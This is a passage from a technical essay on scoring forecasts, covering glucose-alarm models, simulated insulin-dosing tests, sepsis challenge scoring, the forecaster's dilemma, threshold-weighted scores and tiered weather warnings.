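| PEDAP | 2–5 | 21 | GRU (29.5) | Weighted PatchMLP (2.04%) | GRU (49.5%) |
| IOBP2 | 6–79 | 67 | GRU (24.1) | Weighted PatchMLP (1.06%) | DLinear (85.5%) |

In no trial was one model best on all three measures. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but not all. In IOBP2, the weighted PatchMLP had the fewest forecasts in the dangerous zones but the highest RMSE of any trained model. DLinear, a simple linear model that uses only past glucose, gave the most early warnings in two trials but wasn't best on either of the other measures. *MetaboNet-Bench* reports a similar result for forecasts up to 30 minutes ahead. A neural network was best overall, but a straight line through the last 15 minutes had the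 lowest RMSE in the lowest glucose ranges.

In DCLP3, a forecast that repeats the last reading had 0.96% of its points in zones C to E, and DLinear had 0.70%. Most papers would report both as about 99% clinically acceptable. But the repeated reading failed to give 15 minutes' warning for 25% of lows, compared with 8% for DLinear.

An alarm based on the last reading is an ordinary low-glucose alarm with a raised threshold. A CGM can provide it without any forecasting, so it is the natural baseline. For the children in DCLP5, this alarm and AttenGluco, a neural network, each gave slightly more than two false alarms per day.

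| Warning needed (minutes) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttenGluco | 93% | 83% | 60% | 43% | 31% | 23% |
| Last reading repeated | 91% | 66% | 43% | 29% | 21% | 15% |

Counting any alarm before a low as a success would show almost no benefit from forecasting. The benefit is largest for someone who needs 10 to 15 minutes of warning. Someone who needs half an hour, perhaps because a caregiver has to reach them, would get a useful warning from either system for fewer than one in four lows.

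The same budget can also give quite different shares of correct alarms for different patients. The children in DCLP5 had about one low a day, and around three in ten of AttenGluco's alarms were correct. Lows were less than half as common in DCLP3, so about one alarm in seven was correct. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the pumps in the DCLP trials and PEDAP can suspend insulin when they predict a low. If that prevented the low, a correct alarm counts as false.

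A false-alarm budget also helps to show whether a weighted training loss improves a model or just lowers all its forecasts, because tuning the cutoff cancels most of the effect of a general shift. The weighted PatchMLP in the table uses Khamesian's loss. In all four trials, it gave 15 minutes' warning of more lows than the ordinary PatchMLP, at similar false-alarm rates. The gain was only one to three percentage points in three trials, which could be chance, but recall rose from 39% to 48% in PEDAP, so the weighting seems to have improved the model's predictions of lows at least in those young children.

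### Lows soon after an insulin dose

An insulin pump delivers a steady background flow, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals and high glucose readings. If a person takes a bolus while an earlier one is still working, the two can combine to cause low blood glucose. Namazi and Shakeri therefore scored low-glucose episodes that began within 30 minutes after a bolus separately from all others.

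With a target of two false alarms a day and 15 minutes of warning, recall averaged 49.5% for lows after a bolus and 67.6% for other lows across eight trained models in each of the four trials. Recall was lower after a bolus in all 32 comparisons, and in 19 of them the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The gap was widest in the children's trials. In PEDAP, the weighted PatchMLP caught only 23% of lows after a bolus but 53% of other lows, so nearly all of its gain from the weights came from the other lows.

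The size of the gap depends on the settings. With 10 minutes of warning instead of 15, recall was lower after a bolus in 24 of the 32 comparisons. The evidence is also uneven. DCLP3's test data had only 32 lows after a bolus, from 11 patients. In IOBP2, the pump gave frequent small boluses automatically, so a low "after a bolus" may have little to do with a meal or a correction.

Part of the gap probably comes from missing information rather than poor models. If a low begins ten minutes after a bolus, a warning 15 minutes ahead has to come before the bolus, when the model has no data about it. The low itself may have an earlier cause, since insulin takes time to act. Whatever the reason, the patient gets no warning of a low just after adding insulin. Better training can't supply the missing information, so developers might do more good by adding a check at the moment of the bolus.

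### Choosing between insulin plans

A recording can't show what would have happened with a different dose, so Namazi and Shakeri tested dosing in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the FDA accepts. They simulated 100 adults for 15 days, with a version of the Control-IQ pump software managing their insulin, and trained new models on these records. They then took four moments on the last day for each of 20 test subjects, giving 80 four-hour episodes.

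They ran each episode many times with the same history and meals but different insulin. Some runs multiplied the basal rate by a factor of 0 to 4. Others added a bolus of up to three times the person's average. The models received each insulin plan in advance and forecast the resulting glucose.

The test compares the predicted and true effects of a treatment change, not the glucose values. Suppose glucose would be 180 mg/dL under the original plan and 140 with extra insulin, and a model forecasts 175 and 190, respectively. The true effect is −40 and the predicted effect is +15. The model gets the direction wrong and misses the effect by 55, even though its forecast for the original plan was off by only 5.

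Each model also chose a plan. The measure of harm was the blood glucose risk function, squared, multiplied by ten and averaged over the four hours. The model picked the plan with the lowest forecast risk, and its regret is

regret = simulated risk with the model's plan − simulated risk with the best plan

By this formula, a regret of 3.9 is about the difference between spending the four hours at 200 mg/dL and spending them at 180. These are the results, with the direction and size of each effect measured at the end of the four hours:

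| Model | Basal: right direction | Basal: error in effect (mg/dL) | Basal: regret | Bolus: right direction | Bolus: error in effect (mg/dL) | Bolus: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 4.7% | 141 | 4.9 | 85.7% | 26 | 3.8 |
| GRU | 9.5% | 87 | 4.7 | 76.2% | 30 | 3.1 |
| iTransformer | 6.1% | 98 | 4.6 | 47.8% | 38 | 3.7 |
| PatchMLP | 5.9% | 100 | 4.7 | 76.4% | 31 | 1.9 |
| Weighted PatchMLP | 5.6% | 100 | 4.7 | 73.4% | 31 | 1.7 |
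| AttenGluco | 5.5% | 98 | 4.5 | 61.7% | 39 | 2.0 |
| DLinear | – | 52 | 5.0 | – | 37 | 3.9 |

In more than 90% of cases, six models wrongly predicted that more basal insulin would raise glucose. DLinear's glucose forecasts do not depend on insulin, so it always predicts no effect and serves as a baseline. For changes in basal insulin, the other six models were all less accurate than this baseline. Every model also led to worse basal plans than keeping the original plan, which had a regret of 3.0.

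The bolus results look better, but only at the end of the four hours. At two hours, each model predicted the right direction of the effect in fewer than half of the cases, and assuming no effect was more accurate than any of them. This probably explains why ARIMAX, a linear time-series model, best predicted the final effect of a bolus but had nearly the same regret as keeping the original plan. The risk is averaged over all four hours, and for much of that time ARIMAX wrongly predicted that the bolus would raise glucose. Using its forecasts to choose doses resulted in no added insulin in 67 of the 80 episodes.

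The regrets should be interpreted cautiously because the test favors large doses. In 38 of the 80 episodes, the best plan was the largest one available, for basal and bolus alike. Insulin keeps working after the four hours end, and the score doesn't count any lows it causes later. Namazi and Shakeri repeated the test with smaller maximum doses and the models still chose poorly, but the repeat doesn't remove the problem. They also stress that the results are not dosing advice. The errors in direction are the stronger finding because they don't depend on how the test measures risk, although they come from simulated patients and models trained on simulated data.

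### How a model can be accurate and wrong about insulin

The models' training data came from a controller that gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. Suppose it delivers one unit an hour when glucose is heading for 120 mg/dL, and two units an hour when a meal is pushing glucose to 200. A model that forecasts 120 whenever the rate is one unit and 200 whenever it is two has an RMSE of zero on these records. But if the model is used to predict the effect of doubling the rate from one unit to two, it forecasts a rise of 80 mg/dL. This error is due to confounding, because the meal causes both the extra insulin and the higher glucose, but the model attributes the higher glucose to the insulin.

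The simulated data show the same pattern. In the ordinary records, each extra unit of basal insulin went with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher. When Namazi and Shakeri changed the insulin themselves, each extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. For boluses, glucose was 7.5 mg/dL higher per unit in the records and 3.3 mg/dL lower when they changed the dose. They consider confounding a likely explanation for the reversed effects but don't claim to have proved it is the only one.

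Choosing models by RMSE doesn't prevent them from using insulin as a sign of rising glucose, because doing so lowers the RMSE as long as the same controller sets the doses. A model with this fault can still work well in an alarm, which only has to predict what will happen under the usual treatment, but it is dangerous when used to choose the treatment. The ARIMAX model was the most accurate of 238 versions on ordinary simulated records, with an RMSE of 27 mg/dL over the four hours. Yet in 36 of the 38 episodes where the best plan was four times the usual basal insulin, the plan selected with ARIMAX stopped basal insulin completely.

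### A time-dependent score for sepsis

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, also requires early warnings. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, describe a public challenge in which algorithms had to decide every hour whether an intensive care patient was going to develop it. The score for each hour depends on how far away the onset is:

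| Hour | Score for an alarm | Score for no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 |
| 12 hours before | 0 | 0 |
| 6 hours before | 1 | 0 |
| At onset | 0.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2 |
| Any hour, in a patient who never develops sepsis | −0.05 | 0 |

From 12 hours before onset to three hours after, the scores change linearly between these points. The final result is a skill score, which adds up the scores for all hours and all patients and rescales the total so that the baseline of never raising an alarm gets 0 and the best possible alarms get 1.

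The penalties imply a very low decision threshold. Six hours before onset, a missed alarm loses 1 point and a false alarm loses 0.05, so an algorithm should raise an alarm when the probability exceeds 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5%. The organizers chose the values to reflect broad clinical realities and note that a hospital could substitute its own.

The score accounts for timing, but it counts hours rather than episodes. For one patient with sepsis, a single alarm six hours before onset gets only 6% of the possible gain over raising no alarm, while an algorithm that first raises an alarm at onset and keeps it on for three more hours gets 42%. This ranking makes sense if staff tend to ignore the first alarm, but not if they treat the patient as soon as it sounds.

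Teams trained their algorithms on public data from hospital systems A and B. The organizers then tested them on hidden patients from both, and on patients from a third system, C, whose data no team had seen. Reyna and colleagues list the leading results:

| Team (first member) | A | B | C | All hidden patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrill | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| Du | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
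| Zabihi | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
| Li | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
| Singh | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |
| Yang (unofficial entry) | 0.430 | 0.422 | −0.048 | 0.364 |

At the third hospital system (C), all six algorithms did worse than one that never raises an alarm. Across all the entries, an algorithm's rank at A or B was almost uncorrelated with its rank at C.

The results for ROC area were very different. Reyna and colleagues (2020) found that rankings by ROC area at A and B had correlations of about 0.94 with the ranking at C. A likely explanation for the difference is that the teams had tuned their alarm cutoffs for the first two systems, and those cutoffs were wrong for the third. A wrong cutoff doesn't affect the ROC area, which is calculated without choosing one.

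Later papers can make the results look better than they were. *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* reports that one team's score fell from 0.522 on the public data to 0.364 on a hidden dataset from a third hospital. But 0.364 appears to be the unofficial entry's score across all hidden patients, and the entry scored −0.048 at the third hospital alone.

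A hospital that wants to use such an algorithm should therefore reset the cutoff on some of its own patients and score the alarms on others. In the glucose trials, a cutoff chosen to give two false alarms a day gave as many as 2.8, even though the test patients came from the same trial as the patients used to set it.

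## Weighting costly outcomes without rewarding dishonest forecasts

Judging forecasters only on cases where a dangerous event happened, such as sepsis or low glucose, gives them a reason to predict danger all the time, because false alarms aren't counted. Giving dangerous outcomes extra weight also encourages forecasters to overstate danger, though less strongly. A scorer can avoid both problems by weighting decision thresholds instead of outcomes. These thresholds are the values, of glucose or rainfall for example, at which people act differently.

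### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how the public tends to evaluate forecasts only after a disaster. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in a trial over the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015, but the trial still gives seismologists a reason to warn even when the risk is tiny.

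Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, one-third of which was predictable. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, a second forecaster always gave the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. For the CRPS columns, each forecaster gave a full distribution. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Forecaster | MSE, all outcomes | MSE, highest 5% | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% |
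|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Very high outcomes occur mostly when unpredictable noise pushes the value up. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecasts average 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's forecasts average 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

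The problem shrinks as outcomes become more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the perfect forecaster also ranked first on extreme outcomes. Splitting results by true glucose is therefore fairly safe for a meter, whose readings are close to the true values, but riskier for forecasts an hour or two ahead. A model that always forecasts 60 mg/dL is never off by more than 20 mg/dL when true glucose is between 40 and 70. On those lows alone, it would beat both of the models that Passant and Corradini compared.

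*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains the bias with supermarket sales. Expected sales are always above zero, so every item that sold nothing had a forecast that was too high, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Tichy recommends grouping items by forecast instead of by sales. If the forecasts are good, items with a forecast of about ten will sell about ten on average. The same check works for glucose. When a person's glucose has a 20% chance of being 60 and will otherwise be 140, the mean forecast of 124 is 64 too high whenever glucose is low. But over many such forecasts, glucose will average 124.

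Grouping by forecast is a good check on one forecaster, but using forecasts to select the cases for a contest can still go wrong. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that will retire system B unless it beats system A at forecasting heavy rain:

- If the agency scores only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, B's developers should always forecast the amount they would expect if rain did reach 20 mm, however unlikely that is.
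- If it scores hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, they can raise a forecast to 20 whenever they expect that number to beat A's.
- If it scores only hours when A forecast at least 20 mm, A's developers can stop at 19.9 and prevent any comparison.

### How outcome weights move the best forecast

Most weighted scores keep every case and give the dangerous ones more weight. Suppose a scorer counts the squared error four times when glucose turns out to be 60. For the person with a 20% chance of a low, the expected score of a forecast x is

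0.2 × 4 × (x − 60)² + 0.8 × (x − 140)² = 0.8 × (x − 60)² + 0.8 × (x − 140)²

The two outcomes now count equally, so the best forecast is halfway between them, at 100 instead of 124.

Gneiting proved the general rule that weighting a score by the outcome has the same effect on the best forecast as multiplying each outcome's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A fourfold weight on lows turns a 20% chance of a low into 50%. Cichosz and colleagues trained their network with a weight of ten on lows, which would turn the same 20% into 71% and move the best forecast to 83. Glucose-specific MSE has milder penalties and moves the best forecast to about 111.

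If the weighted score is the true loss, so that an error during a low really does four times the harm, then 100 is the forecast that does the least harm and the score should reward it. But 100 is then a recommendation for one purpose and no longer an estimate of average glucose. A dose calculator that treats it as an average will give too little insulin, and a doctor who averages many such forecasts will think the patient's glucose is lower than it is.

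The weighted forecast may also be a poor warning of lows. With the fourfold weight, the best forecast in this example falls below 70 only when the probability of a low exceeds 64%. Lowering that threshold to 10% would require a weight of 63. So a developer who chooses a weight of nine because a missed low is nine times as bad as a false alarm won't get a model that warns at 10%.

Outcome weights do more harm to probability forecasts, because users expect to combine these forecasts with their own losses. Under the fourfold weight, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a 50% chance of a low when the real chance is 20%. Someone who eats sugar whenever the chance reaches 30% would then eat it unnecessarily. They already allowed for the danger of a low when they set that threshold, so the inflated probability counts the danger twice.

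### Scoring one threshold at a time

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, break scores for the mean into the smallest useful pieces. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a threshold θ, the elementary score is

S_θ(x, y) = |y − θ| if x and y are on opposite sides of θ, and 0 otherwise

In their example, an investor can pay θ now for an unknown return y, and does so if the forecast return is above θ. If the investor pays 70 and gets back 60, the loss is 10. If the forecast is too low and the investor passes up a return of 90 at the same price, the missed gain is 20. A wrong forecast that still leads to the right decision causes no loss.

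Squared error is twice the sum of these scores over all thresholds. Only thresholds between the forecast and the outcome contribute, so

2 ∫ S_θ(x, y) dθ = 2 × (y − x)² ÷ 2 = (y − x)²

For a true value of 60 and a forecast of 90, the elementary score rises steadily from 0 to 30 as the threshold increases from 60 to 90. The area under this line is 450, half the squared error of 900.

Squared error therefore gives every threshold the same weight, whether it is 70 or 300 mg/dL. A scorer can change these weights without encouraging dishonest forecasts, because the mean (124 in the example) is a best forecast at each threshold separately and therefore also for any weighted sum.

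At a threshold of 70, the missed low in Forecast 1 (60/90) loses 10. The overestimated high in Forecast 2 (280/320) loses nothing, because both values are above 70. This reverses the ranking by MSE. The table gives the average elementary score over the five readings at three thresholds:

| | Threshold 70 | Threshold 180 | Threshold 300 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 (wrong only at the low value) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
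| Forecast 2 (wrong only at the high value) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 320 |
| Forecast 3 (50 too high everywhere) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2,500 |
| Forecast 4 (order reversed) | 44 | 62 | 0 | 22,600 |

### Reading a Murphy diagram

A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average elementary score against the threshold. Lower scores are better, and the area under a curve is half the forecast's MSE. Forecast 1's curve is zero except at thresholds between 60 and 90, where it rises to 6. Forecast 2's curve is zero except between 280 and 320, where it rises to 8. Forecast 2 is therefore better for someone who needs to know about lows, and Forecast 1 is better for someone who acts only at very high glucose.

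If one forecast's curve is never above another's, it is at least as good under every consistent scoring function for the mean. It is therefore at least as good for every user whose losses can be built from elementary scores, and those users don't have to agree on the weights. Forecasts 1 and 2 both beat Forecast 3 in this sense, although Forecast 3 had a perfect correlation. Forecast 2 doesn't beat even the reversed forecast for every user, because the reversed forecast never goes above 280 and so never misleads a person who acts only above 300.

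With real data, the curves can change direction only at a limited number of points, so software can check the whole comparison by evaluating the curves at and just below each forecast value. The result applies only to the sample. Ehm and colleagues compared US inflation forecasts from surveys of professional forecasters and consumers over 129 quarters. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, but the confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold, so neither lead is reliable. The professionals' recession probabilities beat those from a model based on interest rates at every threshold, but the bands excluded zero only for users with low cost-loss ratios.

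### Choosing the quantity as well as the weights

Lerch and colleagues had seen no obvious way to emphasize extremes when scoring single-number forecasts without creating the dilemma. Taggart provided one by adding up elementary scores over only the thresholds of interest. For thresholds below a, the threshold-weighted squared error is

- (y − x)² if the forecast and the outcome are both below a
- (a − y)² if only the outcome is below a
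- (y − x)² − (y − a)² if only the forecast is below a
- 0 if neither is below a

With a = 70, the overestimated high scores 0 and the missed low (a forecast of 90 when glucose is 60) scores 100. The opposite error, a forecast of 60 when glucose is 90, scores 500. The score therefore penalizes a false low five times as much as a missed low, which is the wrong way round for an alarm. This happens because elementary scores for the mean measure the distance from the outcome to the threshold, and 90 is further than 60 from the thresholds between 60 and 70. Changing the weights on the thresholds can't fix this, because it doesn't change the penalty for a miss relative to a false alarm at any one threshold.

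A scorer who considers a missed low nine times as bad as a false alarm should ask for a different quantity, the 10th percentile of glucose. This is below 70 whenever the chance of a low is clearly above 10%. In the example it is 60, so an honest forecaster shows the low. The elementary scores for this percentile are fixed penalties of 0.9 for a miss and 0.1 for a false alarm. Adding them up over thresholds below 70 gives these results:

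| True value/forecast | Squared error | Squared error, thresholds below 70 | 10th-percentile score, thresholds below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/90 | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| 90/60 | 900 | 500 | 1 |
| 40/60 | 400 | 400 | 18 |
| 280/320 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 260/240 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matches the clinical concerns best, but it is fair only to forecasters who knew they should report a 10th percentile. A model trained to forecast the mean would score badly on it for the same reason Gneiting's statistician scored badly on percentage error.

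### Weighting thresholds in a predicted distribution

The CRPS also adds up scores over thresholds, and the threshold-weighted CRPS gives each threshold x a weight w(x):

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² w(x) dx

For lows, w(x) could be 1 below 70 and 0 elsewhere. The weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so the score remains proper, and false alarms still count. Here are the expected scores for three reports when the real chance of a low is 20%:

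| Reported chance of a low | CRPS | CRPS, lows counted four times | CRPS, lows only | CRPS, thresholds below 70 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 12.8 | 43.5 | 51.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 20 | 32 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 64 | 64 | 0 | 8 |

The honest report wins under the ordinary and the threshold-weighted CRPS. Counting lows four times favors 50%, and scoring only lows favors certainty.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, weighting only the thresholds above the 95th percentile gave the perfect forecaster a score of 0.018, the long-run average 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. This restores the right order, but the first two differ by only 0.001. Threshold weights are worth using because they match what users care about, but they don't necessarily make it easier to tell good forecasters apart. When Lerch and colleagues tested a correct normal distribution against one with heavier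 tails, the unweighted log score was much better at identifying the correct one than weighted scores that focused on the far tail.

An outcome-weighted score can also be made proper by reweighting the forecast distribution in the same way before scoring it. But if the weights select only lows, the score depends on how severe the forecaster thought a low would be and not on how likely they thought it was, so a forecaster who gave a 1% chance of a low could tie with one who gave 90%. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) explain this drawback in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*. For such weather, they recommend the threshold-weighted CRPS or a related score that is identical to it in the usual case.

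### AI weather models and extreme rain

In *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, Loveday and Hertneky (2025) used the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare GraphCast with HRRR, an American physics-based model. HRRR's grid spacing is 3 km, and GraphCast's is roughly 25 km. They scored 32 months of forecasts of six-hour rainfall, made up to two days ahead, against observations from weather stations across the United States. The weighted score counted only thresholds above each location's 99th percentile.

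Both models give a single number at each grid point. To get a distribution and reduce the double penalty for slightly misplaced rain, Loveday and Hertneky treated all the grid points around a station as equally likely forecasts for it. They matched the areas, about 21 by 27 km and 63 by 81 km, as closely as the grids allowed.

| Comparison | CRPS, all thresholds | CRPS, extreme thresholds only |
|---|---|---|
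| Single grid points | HRRR better in the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at all lead times |
| Areas of similar size | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only |

Neither model is best for every purpose. GraphCast scored better on extremes at single grid points, which is surprising because it predicted heavy rain much less often than stations recorded it. The double penalty probably explains much of GraphCast's advantage, since HRRR did better at short lead times once the comparison allowed for small location errors. When Loveday and Hertneky moved the threshold to the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better only at six hours and only for the larger area. Threshold weights remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the scorer still has to decide how people will use the map.

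Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, criticize earlier comparisons that scored models only when an extreme occurred. One of these, by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking weather. Biegert and colleagues compared the European centre's physics-based model with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, using global forecasts from 2020. They converted each model's single-number forecasts into distributions, requiring that a higher forecast never lead to a lower distribution, and scored the distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS. The AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings, even for thresholds at record levels.

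These results don't show that Zhang and colleagues' conclusion was only an effect of the forecaster's dilemma, because the conversion also corrects each model's bias. If a model always predicts extremes that are too weak, the conversion corrects that error, but a user who relies on the unconverted forecasts will still underestimate the extremes. Biegert and colleagues also fitted the conversion to the same data they used for scoring. Their results therefore measure how much information the forecasts contain, and a user who had to learn the correction from earlier years would probably do somewhat worse.

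### Scoring tiered warnings

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's annual targets for fire weather warnings are to detect at least 70% of events and to have no more than 40% of warnings turn out false. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022) point out in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* that these targets can encourage forecasters to warn only when they are almost certain. That is the best way to meet both targets if, late in the year, detection is comfortably above 70% but too many warnings have been false.

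Their alternative is the FIRM score, short for "fixed risk multicategorical". It has four settings, shown here with their example of rain warnings:

1. **Category thresholds.** Heavy rain starts above 50 mm in a day and very heavy rain above 100 mm.
2. **Threshold weights.** An error at 100 mm counts four times as much as one at 50 mm.
3. **Risk parameter.** A miss costs 0.75 and a false alarm 0.25, before the weights. Forecasters should therefore issue the highest warning whose level has more than a 25% chance of being reached.
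4. **Discount distance.** This reduces the penalty for near misses and close false alarms. It is zero in the example, which means no discount.

The first three settings give a table of penalties:

| Warning issued | Up to 50 mm falls | 50–100 mm falls | Over 100 mm falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Heavy rain | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Very heavy rain | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

Issuing no warning before 120 mm of rain is a miss at both thresholds, so the penalty is 0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.75. With a discount distance of 10 mm, failing to warn of 52 mm would get only a fifth of the full penalty for a miss at 50 mm. The discount makes the score more realistic where damage grows gradually. But the best warning then depends on how far the rain might exceed the threshold as well as on the chance of exceeding it, which is harder to explain to forecasters.

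A glucose monitor with alerts at 70 and 54 mg/dL could use the same score, with lower values placed in more dangerous categories. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) extends two versions of FIRM to warnings that combine the severity of an event with its likelihood.

Loveday and Carroll (2024), in *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts*, applied FIRM to Australia's heatwave warnings. They gave the threshold for a severe heatwave twice the weight of the threshold for an extreme one, because deciding whether to warn at all matters more than choosing the level. They weighted misses and false alarms equally, as the Bureau of Meteorology had specified. Over four seasons, the forecasts scored better than never warning, but only up to two days ahead. At longer range, most of the penalty came from forecasting heatwaves too often.

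### The dispute over subjective weights

The rain example gives the higher threshold four times the weight of the lower one, and the heatwave score gives it half the weight. Both choices have sensible reasons behind them, but neither is based on data about harm. Loveday and Hertneky also accept that choosing a threshold for extreme rain is somewhat subjective. Researchers could try several weightings and publish the one that favors their own model, which is a fair objection to this approach.

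The usual reply is that unweighted scores have implicit weights too. MSE gives the thresholds from 280 to 320 mg/dL as much weight as those from 50 to 90, and the Brier score averages over cost-loss ratios that may not apply to any user. Similarly, Taggart and colleagues argue that if every threshold in a tiered warning has the same weight, a system that forecasts the worst events poorly can still score well because those events are rare.

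I find the reply convincing but limited. No score is neutral, so a researcher who reports only RMSE has also chosen how to weigh harms. But this doesn't show that any particular set of weights is right, and conventional scores have the advantage that nobody chose them to make a new model look good. Researchers who use their own weights can get the same protection by publishing those weights before they see the results.

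When the costs are unknown, Taggart and colleagues suggest weighting each threshold by 1 divided by how often the outcome exceeds it. This keeps common events from dominating the score, but the weights reflect rarity, not harm, so the method is only a stopgap. The economist Andrew Patton argues that whoever requests forecasts should name the loss function in advance. Ehm and colleagues agree for cases where forecasters are paid by their score, but they note that a national weather service has too many kinds of user for one loss function, and that costs may be unknown or confidential. For those cases they recommend Murphy diagrams, which show the results before anyone applies weights.

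Taggart and colleagues' rain data show how much the choice can matter. They compared the Bureau's official forecasts with an automated system at 110 places in New South Wales over two years. The total penalties below come from rescoring their published counts with different costs for a miss relative to a false alarm, while keeping the cost of one miss plus one false alarm fixed:

| A miss costs | Automated system | Official forecast |
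|---|---|---|
| The same as a false alarm | 467 | 761 |
| Three times as much (their choice) | 555 | 567 |
| Nine times as much | 609 | 451 |

At the chosen ratio, the difference could easily be due to chance. Misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty but only 49% of the official forecast's, so raising the penalty for a miss favors the official forecast. The other two rows exaggerate this effect somewhat, because both sets of warnings used a probability threshold of 25%. Forecasters who knew that a miss counted nine times as much as a false alarm would have warned at 10% instead.

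## Checking a weighted score against the decisions it stands for

Anyone who weights a score by harm assumes that forecasts with better scores will lead to better decisions. That assumption can be wrong even when the weights look sensible. Researchers can test it by working out what people would have done with each forecast, then checking whether the models with the best scores also led to the best decisions. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) included the relationship to decisions among their criteria for judging error measures for economic forecasts, along with reliability, sensitivity to small changes and protection against outliers.

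### How to run the test

1. Choose a rule that turns a value into an action, such as a hospital's insulin guideline, and state the loss from each wrong action. The losses should not come from the score under test, because the two would then agree automatically.
2. Apply the rule to the forecasts and again to the true values, and add up the losses wherever the actions differ.
3. Rank the models by these losses and by each candidate score.
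4. Repeat the comparison with other plausible losses and weights, as the allocation study did with different amounts of supply.
5. Estimate how much the rankings could change with other patients or other years.
6. Run a trial if possible, since the first five steps use only recorded data.

In the third step, the number of models that change places matters less than the loss from choosing by the score. Suppose three models have these results, where lower is better in every column:

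| Model | RMSE (mg/dL) | Weighted score | Loss from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0.30 | 52 |
| B | 20 | 0.24 | 41 |
| C | 21 | 0.26 | 40 |

The weighted score ranks B and C in the wrong order, but choosing B instead of C adds a loss of only 1, compared with 12 for choosing A because of its RMSE.

Rare events make the fifth step difficult. Suppose the test data contain 30 severe lows, of which one model catches 21 and another 17. Both catch 12 of the same lows, so the comparison depends on the 14 that only one model catches, 9 by the first and 5 by the second. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time. This figure assumes the lows are independent, which they aren't if several come from the same person. A scorer should therefore resample whole patients instead of single readings and see how often the ranking changes. Resampling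 can't help much when the data contain only one event, such as the severe season in the influenza comparison.

### Nine patients in intensive care

Hripcsak and Albers (2022) compared glucose scores with simulated treatment decisions in a neurological intensive care unit at Columbia University's medical center. They chose nine patients who had stayed more than four days and had frequent glucose measurements. They excluded patients with type 1 diabetes because their models assume that the body makes some insulin.

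They forecast each patient's glucose with four physiological models. The simplest assumes that glucose decays toward the patient's average. The most complex includes nutrition and has 12 changing quantities and 70 parameters. After each measurement, a statistical method adjusted the model to the patient. For some patients, the parameter estimates for some models did not converge to usable values, which left 29 runs.

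Hripcsak and Albers scored every run with 13 metrics of four kinds:

- RMSE in mg/dL.
- Five measures on a glucose scale based on estimated costs, including RMSE on that scale and the errors in the highest and lowest values.
- Four differences in treatment: the insulin rate, emergency glucose, whether to withhold insulin, and whether to notify a physician.
- Three summaries of the Parkes zones: the average, the root mean square and the worst zone. (Their text once describes six zones, A to F, but the grid has five.)

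For the cost scale, they estimated very roughly how much worse each glucose level is than 120 mg/dL, with a factor of ten between steps:

| Low glucose (mg/dL) | High glucose (mg/dL) | Consequence | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 180 | Edge of the normal or target range | 10 |
| 65 | 250 | Symptoms start | 100 |
| 40 | 350 | Obvious symptoms | 1,000 |
| 20 | 600 | Coma | 10,000 |
| 0 | No limit | Death | 100,000 |

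Extreme values dominated the results when they used these costs directly, so they switched to the logarithm of the cost, with a minus sign for low glucose. This formula reproduces their values for a glucose of x mg/dL:

g = x ÷ (x + 120) − 0.5

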